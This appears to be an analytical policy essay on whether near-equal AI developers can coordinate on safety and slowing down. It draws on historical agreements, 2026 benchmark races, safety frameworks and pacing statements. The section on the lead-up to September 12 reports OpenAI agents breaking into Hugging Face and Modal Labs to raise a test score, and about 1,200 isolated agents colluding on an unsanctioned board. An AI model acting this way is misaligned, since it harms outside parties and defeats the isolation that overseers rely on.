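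The six main cigarette companies were not equal. In 1970, R. J. Reynolds sold nearly a third of American cigarettes, Philip Morris about a sixth, and Liggett & Myers less than a tenth. The ban on broadcast advertising didn't freeze their positions, and Philip Morris overtook Reynolds in 1983. The companies didn't need to be equal because they didn't have to agree on market shares or trust each other to comply. They only had to prefer that none of them advertise on air, and the law enforced the ban.

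The ban helped the companies at least as clearly as it helped smokers. AI developers who ask for an exemption from antitrust law might likewise use it to avoid the expense of competing, or they might use it to make their models safer.

### CFCs: a leader that came to want limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply and spent years opposing regulation. It worked on substitutes in the 1970s but shelved most of this research around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked too expensive to compete with CFCs.

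DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze production of the main CFCs and then halve it. In March 1988, after stronger evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

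A leading company could want limits on its own product if they also bind its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that DuPont earns 10 if every company keeps selling CFCs, 2 if it alone switches to expensive substitutes, and 15 if every company has to switch, because it has better laboratories than its rivals. It will then refuse to switch alone and lobby for a rule that makes everyone switch. A rival with weaker research might earn 10 from CFCs and only 6 after a general switch, so it will resist the rule. European producers did resist deep cuts, and some suspected that the Americans had substitutes ready and wanted to capture the market.

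Historians disagree about how much commercial advantage mattered to DuPont. Other companies were developing substitutes too, and DuPont couldn't be sure of profiting from them. CFCs provided only a few percent of its revenue, so it had less to lose than a company that depended on them. It also risked lawsuits and separate American rules that wouldn't apply to its foreign competitors.

The treaty nonetheless shows that a gap can help an agreement if the leader is ahead in what the agreement requires. For AI developers, that would mean being ahead in safety research. A developer with the best safeguards might welcome strict tests that its rivals would struggle to pass. But a developer that is ahead in capabilities might resist a rule that slows everyone, because it may let rivals catch up.

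The Montreal Protocol also dealt with outsiders, whom a club of leading companies can't control. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them. Every country eventually joined, and production of CFCs almost ended. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. Detecting the rise took about six years, even though the gas can be measured in the atmosphere. Researchers used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

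### Fixed ratios at sea

Unlike the companies in these cases, navies had to settle how far ahead each could be. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Japan's navy took about a third of its national budget in 1921. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three countries scrapped many battleships, stopped most new construction for ten years, and accepted fixed limits on their total tonnage. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons.

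Japan had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, which was not enough. At 60%, it would be 67% stronger, and the planners thought Japan could not defend itself. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that its government would settle for 60%, so the American negotiators refused to offer more.

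In return, Britain and the United States promised Japan not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases nearby, the American fleet would arrive weakened after a long voyage, and part of it would have to stay in the Atlantic. So although the ratio was unequal, the two sides would be closer to equal where they were likely to fight.

The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build in large shipyards, so each navy could watch the others well enough. The limits on battleships held until the end of 1936. The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number. The navies soon began competing to build cruisers just within the limits, and some Japanese and Italian ships exceeded them. A conference in 1927 failed to solve the problem, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the number of cruisers for the top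 three navies.

The ranking lasted only as long as Japan, in third place, accepted it. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and they gained influence as Japan expanded into China. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, and when the others refused, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The ratio may have been Japan's reason for leaving or only a pretext, since by then its government wanted more territory and a fleet to protect it.

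### Missiles at rough parity

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union are the best example of an agreement between near equals. In 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, it proposed freezing the number on both sides. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have kept it far behind, and built missiles quickly for the rest of the decade. Talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, and led to the SALT I agreements of 1972.

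The two sides were only roughly equal, and the agreement allowed them different numbers of missiles. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted this because it had more bombers and better technology for putting several warheads on one missile, neither of which the agreement limited. A separate treaty limited both sides to the same small number of missile defenses, so that each could still retaliate and neither would be tempted to strike first.

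Equality mattered a great deal in domestic politics. Many American senators disliked the visible Soviet advantage in missiles, and Congress asked the president to seek equal levels in any future treaty. The next agreement, signed in 1979, limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Negotiators might find a fair exchange between different kinds of strength and still be unable to defend it at home. The head of an AI company could have the same trouble explaining to investors why a rival is allowed to use more chips.

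Each side could check the limits by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 an American satellite spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile defense treaty didn't allow one. The United States complained for years but didn't leave the treaty over it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States didn't need to punish the breach immediately, because one radar couldn't give the Soviet Union a decisive lead.

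As with cruisers and cigarette advertising, competition moved to what the agreement left out. Parity helped the two countries agree on limits for launchers, which satellites could easily count, but the warheads inside a missile were harder to count. Over the next decade, both countries added thousands of warheads while keeping to most of the launcher limits.

### Parity or an agreed ranking?

The Washington treaty shows that rivals can agree on unequal limits, but each must prefer its position under the agreement to the one it expects without it. In 1922 Japan was behind and likely to fall further behind, since the American economy was several times as large and Congress had already approved a huge fleet. If Japan expected to have half the American tonnage after ten more years of racing, a limit of 60% was a good offer. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1964, but a freeze was a bad offer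 because it could hope to catch up.

Whether the gap is growing or shrinking may therefore matter as much as its size. An AI developer six months behind might accept a rule that preserves the gap if it is running out of money or chips, but it will refuse if it expects to catch up by next year. Tied developers avoid much of this problem when each expects to stay tied, but they can disagree about who will be ahead in a year.

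A ranking is also harder to define for AI than for battleships. Navies could count tons, although even they had to consider bases and geography to make the numbers acceptable. Developers would have to agree on a measure of capability, and then on how much of a lead each deserves. Nobody has to justify equal limits, and Japan's demand in 1934 suggests that they also keep any party from campaigning against the agreement as an insult. But France resented getting the same limit as Italy, so equality can also offend a country that thinks it deserves more.

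This evidence comes from very few cases, and they are not a fair sample, because people remember the agreements that rivals reached and seldom record the cases in which nobody proposed one. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. Nuclear power and chemicals both faced that distrust, so comparing them provides little evidence of what unequal rivals do when no one is pressing them.

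Nearly all of these cases involved outside pressure. The agreements on nuclear power and chemicals each followed a disaster, and the agreement on CFCs followed the discovery of the ozone hole. Cigarette makers faced hostile regulators and anti-smoking messages. The naval powers had just been through a world war, and the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Any of these pressures could have led rivals to restrain themselves, whether or not they were evenly matched.

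The American and Soviet case comes closest to isolating the effect of parity, because the rivals stayed the same while the gap between them closed. But satellites also improved between 1964 and 1972, missile defenses threatened to start an expensive new arms race, and the Soviet Union had quarreled with China. Although the agreement came after parity, these other changes might have led to it anyway.

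The six cases show that restraint does not require equal parties. They are much less informative about whether equality makes restraint easier, since only one clearly involved nearly equal parties. None limited the speed of research, which is what pacing would require of AI developers. The battleship treaty came closest, and it worked for as long as it did partly because no country could hide a battleship under construction for long.

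## How AI developers have behaved while nearly level

AI developers have to rely on test scores to judge how close they are to each other. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index when it came out on November 9, 2026, passing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had led with 169. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two companies were roughly tied again.

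### What five points are worth

To turn a gap into time, divide it by the speed at which the best score is rising. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. The faster the frontier moves, the less time five points represent:

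| Period | Points per year | Five points in months |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 10 |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, June to November 2026 | about 27 | 2.2 |

The last row is a rough estimate because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests. Recalculation raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar rise, progress was closer to 20 points a year, and five points represented three months of progress.

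Fable 5.2 led alone for only about a week, much less than any of these figures, which estimate how long a developer would need to gain five points starting from its released model. OpenAI evidently had a better model almost ready.

A second index also shows a close race. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, and a day later Google's Gemini 4 Neon reached 61. Google had quickly halved its gap to the leader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's best model had 50.

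The indexes don't always agree about who is ahead. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model five points below Claude Fable 5.1, while Epoch had it two points above. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's result, with Astra scoring a record 170 on mathematics but trailing Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, despite weak results in software engineering. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reported hand-graded results on Epoch's own work, put Astra 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

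AI developers can be level on average but far apart in a particular field. If they tried to negotiate a ranking, as the naval powers did in 1922, each could cite a respectable test that favored it.

### How often first place changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, according to Epoch AI, for a median of about seven weeks each. That sounds like constant overtaking, but OpenAI often overtook itself. Grouping the leading models by company gives a calmer picture:

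| Company in first place | From | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 194 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | about 86 |
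| OpenAI | early September 2026 | about 67 |
| Anthropic | November 9, 2026 | about 8, then roughly tied |

Even after GPT-4 lost its long-held lead, OpenAI was ahead 80% of the time until June 2026. Its rivals were seldom far behind, and some changes of leader involved margins too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in Epoch's September data, but an earlier version of the index ranked GPT-5.5 Pro higher. The range of plausible scores for each of these models is about six points wide.

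From 2024 to mid-2026, the leaders were close, but one company was usually ahead. The lead has changed hands more evenly since June 2026, which might make it easier to accept a rule that binds whoever is leading. A few months is too short to establish a pattern.

### Chinese and open-weight models

DeepSeek's r1, released in January 2025, scored higher than every American model except OpenAI's o1, which had come out five weeks earlier. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3. The first American model to pass that score had come out 133 days earlier, so by this measure Chinese developers' lag had grown to more than four months.

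The measured lag also depends heavily on the tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October 2026, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of the model 12 points behind, and the models people could download were 26 points behind. Most of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. That could explain part of the change, though the new tasks may instead be harder in areas where the open models are weak.

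A group of American developers that paused for six months could lose its lead if Chinese developers kept advancing at the same speed, but the Chinese developers might not be able to. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If that is right, Chinese developers would have less to copy during a pause and would slow down too. Anthropic uses this point to argue for tighter controls on China, which would benefit it commercially, so it has an interest in the claim.

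### What public scores miss

In late April 2026, OpenAI's best released model was 5.8 points, or about five months, ahead of Anthropic's. But Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected partners and which has no score in Epoch's data. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, and took first place. The contest in April was therefore probably close, even though OpenAI had a comfortable lead in public scores.

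Releasing a model doesn't always reveal its full ability either. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public but released Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with added safeguards. When the safeguards flagged a request, a weaker model could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, and that nobody outside Anthropic could test Mythos 5 independently.

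In November 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) described a research system that had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing. OpenAI has also published mathematical proofs by internal models. Rivals can infer from such results that a developer has a stronger model than it has released, but not how much stronger. A developer whose released models are ahead therefore can't be sure that it is leading, and may act as if it were tied.

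### Faster and smaller releases

Theories of innovation races predict that closely matched rivals will hurry. Anthropic likewise warned that a neck-and-neck race between the United States and China would push companies to release models sooner and with less safety work. It is easy to check whether the American companies have released models sooner when nearly level.

Anthropic took 448 days to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4. The next six releases in the Opus series came at intervals of 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 and 57 days. OpenAI's six steps from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 took an average of 56 days each. Google was slower until the fall of 2026, when it released four models in seven weeks. The fourth scored one point more than the third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), though it was cheaper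 and faster to run.

Releases have become smaller as well as more frequent. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model broke Epoch's record every 53 days on average, by about 2 points. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company that improves by 14 points a year can release one large upgrade or seven small ones. Small upgrades may be safer, because testers can compare each model with a very similar predecessor. But every release needs its own tests, and testers have fewer weeks to run them.

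It is harder to show that parity is the cause. In the same period, the companies acquired far more money and chips, learned to improve finished models with further training, and began using AI to write most of their code. All of these would speed up releases even without a rival. OpenAI also kept up its pace while ahead. Between December 2025 and April 2026, it broke its own record three times while leading the next company's best released model by 1 to 6 points. Fear of rivals' unreleased models could explain this, but so could a company's ordinary wish to sell its latest product.

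Launch dates look like better evidence of rivalry. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on February 5, 2026. In November 2026, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all came out within ten days. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the last of the three on November 18.

The shared launch date in February, however, does not prove that either company was reacting to the other, because coincidences are common with this many launches. According to Epoch's list, OpenAI released models on 6 days from January 1 to August 13, 2026, Anthropic on 7 and Google on 6. That makes 6 × 7 + 6 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 120 pairs of launches by different companies. If each company chose its launch days at random from the 161 weekdays in this period, the expected number of same-day matches would be 120/161, or about 0.75, and there was one.

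The evidence of a reaction is better for late 2025. After Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which several news organizations reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, 23 days after Google's launch. That spring, OpenAI had needed only 22 days to retake first place from Google.

A company that responds to a rival's release within three weeks must already have a model well on the way, since training a leading model from scratch takes longer than that. It can still change how soon it finishes and releases the model. Much of the safety testing happens in those final weeks, so parity could plausibly reduce the time for testing even if it has little effect on the pace of research. This is an inference from the release dates, which can't confirm it on their own.

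### Has safety testing suffered?

The *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) is the clearest report of shorter testing. According to the article, OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers just days to look for dangers in its newest models, down from several months. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the tests. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

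This fits the prediction well, because GPT-4 went on to lead for almost a year, while the newer models faced rivals a few weeks away. But the report relied mostly on anonymous sources. A week of automated testing in 2025 may also have covered more than a week of manual testing in 2022, so the number of days alone doesn't determine how many dangers testers would miss.

Several companies have also published safety reports late or not at all:

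- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, around the time that OpenAI's o3 took first place from it.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Epoch's index supports this, since GPT-4.1 scored 5 points below the older o1.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, less than a point behind the leader, and published a model card only in August.

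A late report doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests, because it may have finished them and delayed writing them up. But outsiders had to decide whether to use the model before they could see the results. Google's report came out after most of its model's short time in the lead had passed.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models in 2024 was about 40 pages long. Its report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 was 120 pages, and its report on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was more than 200. The later reports cover problems that the earlier ones barely mention, such as whether a model deceives its users or realizes that it is being tested. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, therefore published much more even as competition became closer. But longer reports are an imperfect sign of care, since more capable models have more dangers to describe, and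 a company can document a danger at length and release the model anyway.

Anthropic has also compared American and Chinese developers, between which the gap is wider. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government center found that a version of DeepSeek's r1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are what one would expect if developers that are behind cut corners on safety, but differences in law, money and customers could produce the same result. Weak disclosure also isn't confined to China, as xAI's late report shows.

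AI companies release models more often when they are nearly level, and in some documented cases they have tested for less time or reported late. The evidence doesn't establish a general decline in safety work, and it comes from a period when parity, spending and the dangers were all increasing.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Some make an exception if a rival is less careful. The companies revise these policies often, so the wording below comes from particular versions.

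When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival's release had changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

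Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. In that case, the company would have to acknowledge the danger and urge the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026), the new policy promised a delay if the company's leaders believed both that Anthropic led the race and that the risk of catastrophe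 was significant.

That last condition closely matches the models in which only a developer with a lead can risk holding back alone. It also means that the leading companies could all sincerely promise to slow down if ahead, yet may never have to do so while they are level.

The exceptions for careless rivals could spread one company's lapse to the rest. Suppose five developers all have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and one drops to 4. Under conditions like OpenAI's, the other four could each drop to 5. They couldn't undercut one another any further, because they must stay above the careless rival, as long as they agreed about whose safeguards were stronger. They might not agree, since each knows its own precautions much better than anyone else's.

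Parity makes such a chain more likely to start, because any rival's careless release might trigger a developer's exception. A developer that is two years ahead doesn't face this risk, since no rival has a comparable system. If each rival has a 5% chance of a serious lapse in a given year, independently of the others, a company with two close rivals has a 10% chance of seeing at least one lapse, and a company with six has a 26% chance.

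The reasoning behind the exceptions is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk. But if the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, each additional careless developer adds another chance of disaster. Each company could be right that it adds little risk, even as the total risk becomes large.

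Tying safeguards to what rivals do has some merit. As in the repeated games described earlier, a company has less to gain from relaxing its safeguards if it knows its rivals will do the same. But this works only if the rivals restore their safeguards when the first company does. The exceptions cover when a company may relax its safeguards in much more detail than what would make it tighten them again.

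### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the new model was unusually good at breaking into software. A program called Project Glasswing let those organizations use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported that the Firefox browser's developers had fixed more security bugs in one month with the model than in all of 2025.

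*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review that Epoch AI published in June, found Anthropic's model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them. Anthropic may not have been ahead of its rivals, since OpenAI and Google may have had unreleased models that were also ahead of the trend.

Rivals followed only part of Anthropic's example. A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered vetted professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. Like Anthropic, it limited who could use a model's most dangerous skills. But OpenAI didn't hold back its general models. It released GPT-5.5 on April 23 and took a large lead in the public rankings.

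On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. One explanation for the timing is that Anthropic had needed the new model's safeguards to make a general release safe enough. Another is that GPT-5.5 Pro was by then within a point of Fable 5, so waiting longer would have lost Anthropic customers without keeping such abilities off the market. Both could be true, and the public record isn't enough to distinguish between them.

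The episode supports the view that a lead makes it easier for a developer to hold back alone, but the restraint was limited. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model for about two months. During that time it kept developing models and released two weaker ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If the lead in hacking really was seven months, the delay used up less than a third of it.

The announcement may also have encouraged rivals by showing what was possible. In its paper on China, Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared his country to an army sharpening its swords while the other side had a machine gun. A rival that learns it is so far behind might try harder to catch up, even though the leader has withheld the product.

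Anthropic kept the least burdensome part of the arrangement, the restriction on who can use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Restricting access this way loses a company some customers but doesn't delay its releases, so it can continue when rivals are level. A nine-week delay is harder to repeat, because in November 2026 it would have lasted much longer than Fable 5.2's lead.

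### Racing to the top

Some of Anthropic's leaders think competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and its rivals feel pressure to match them. Rivals can copy the company's published safety methods, and public analyses of risk make it harder for them to stay silent. They also compete with the company for researchers. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

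Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but well enough, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says a company that isn't leading can still influence the others, but less strongly.

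Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, uses that last concession against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces its rivals to run two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. If even the best current practices are far from adequate, as he believes, this is a bad exchange. And if a company can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward to do so.

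The argument depends on how much influence a company loses by not leading, and on how much it speeds up rivals by leading. Neither is easy to measure, but the safety policies offer a test of the first. Anthropic published its original policy in September 2023, when its best models were at least 5 points behind GPT-4, or about ten months of progress at the pace of that time. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Anthropic thus seems to have influenced its rivals although it was well behind. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, around the AI summits in Britain and South Korea, so competition wasn't the only cause of the imitation.

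Parity might strengthen competition on safety. Suppose a customer would give up 3 points of capability for a safer model. The customer would still buy from a careless developer that is 5 points ahead, but would choose the safer developer if the gap were only 1 point. Researchers may likewise favor the safer employer when several companies offer equally interesting work.

The race to the top works only for safety measures that customers and researchers can see and care about, and that don't reduce a company's capability by more than they will accept. Safeguards against misuse, thorough reports and outside inspection may qualify. A long delay probably doesn't, because in a field where a developer can gain 5 points in less than three months, the delayed company soon falls behind by more than the 3 points this customer would accept. The race to the top is therefore most promising for measures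 that barely slow a company down, which excludes pacing. The companies have also copied the weaker parts of one another's policies, and by 2025 all three had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

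## What AI developers have agreed, and whether parity explains it

AI developers have issued joint statements about safety since 2023, and in 2026 they began to talk about slowing down. Most of this consists of statements and unilateral steps, though news reports often call it agreement. Mutual commitments, in which each company promises something because the others do, are much rarer.

### Cooperation before 2026

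In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. The commitment was mutual but undemanding. The forum was the developers' first lasting body for cooperation, and they set it up while OpenAI was well ahead, four months into GPT-4's year-long lead.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Read literally, this is a mutual promise to stop under certain conditions, but each company sets its own level, judges its own compliance, and faces no penalty for a breach. When Anthropic dropped its own promise not to train without adequate safeguards in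 February 2026, the other signatories had no way to object except in public.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 by running their safety tests on each other's released models and publishing the results. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could see how its models behaved without them. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions rather than risk a mistake. Shortly before, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. The two companies could evidently cooperate on testing during a commercial dispute, and neither had to slow down to do it.

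### From the Hugging Face breach to September 12

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company called on the major developers to slow down or temporarily pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic made this call without stopping its own training.

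In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another company, Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

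Later that month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, which Fortune (2026) described as being for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

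One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could help a great deal in a trust game, where doubt about the other players is the only obstacle to cooperation. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That preference defines a trust game, although a company can express it without giving anything up.

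Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training around the end of the summer, after incidents in which their agents had acted in the real world. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' statement, which both companies had endorsed within hours. A pseudonymous commentator, who many believe works at OpenAI, hoped the companies would pause before an incident next time. Each company acted unilaterally and had its own fault to repair. OpenAI later said its September pause had hurt its competitive position.

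On September 12, four heads of rival companies took the same side within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence:

- At 10 a.m., Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right.
- At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing.
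- At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive agreed too, but Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Huang's company, Nvidia, might sell fewer chips in a slowdown. The endorsements were only statements, and nobody defined "slow". In the cartel experiment that Andres analyzed, messages changed behavior only when they were explicit about the plan.

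### Inspectors inside the companies

Amodei's essay contained one commitment, which Anthropic made without waiting for others. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Both companies did what they had promised. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members this kind of access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR. Each company formally acted alone, but OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's example, so this is the clearest case in 2026 of one leading developer matching another's safety measure.

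It is less clear whether the evaluators can police a slowdown. In the models of monitoring, inspection deters a secret sprint only if the rival learns what the inspector found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to share such findings. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that might speed up other developers. Parity probably makes this problem worse, because a leaked method is more useful to a rival that is nearly level and can apply it at once.

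A narrower report could avoid the problem. METR works inside both companies, so it could tell each whether the other was following an agreed rule without revealing any methods. The Swiss company Fides did something similar for European cardboard producers by sending them only totals. The rule would have to be precise, though, and the evidence isn't always clear. METR writes that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw.

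### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Governments also took up some of these ideas. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. By his description, the accord supports such steps but doesn't require developers to admit evaluators.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a mutual commitment in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google was close to the lead by then, so near parity was not enough to bring it into even an undemanding agreement.

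### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for going slower. Anthropic accompanied its proposal with steps it had already taken or was taking on its own.

Under the first, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. If a new model made such research 30% faster than its predecessor did, Anthropic would lose about 4 days of progress at the old speed by waiting 14 days, and about 22 by waiting 75.

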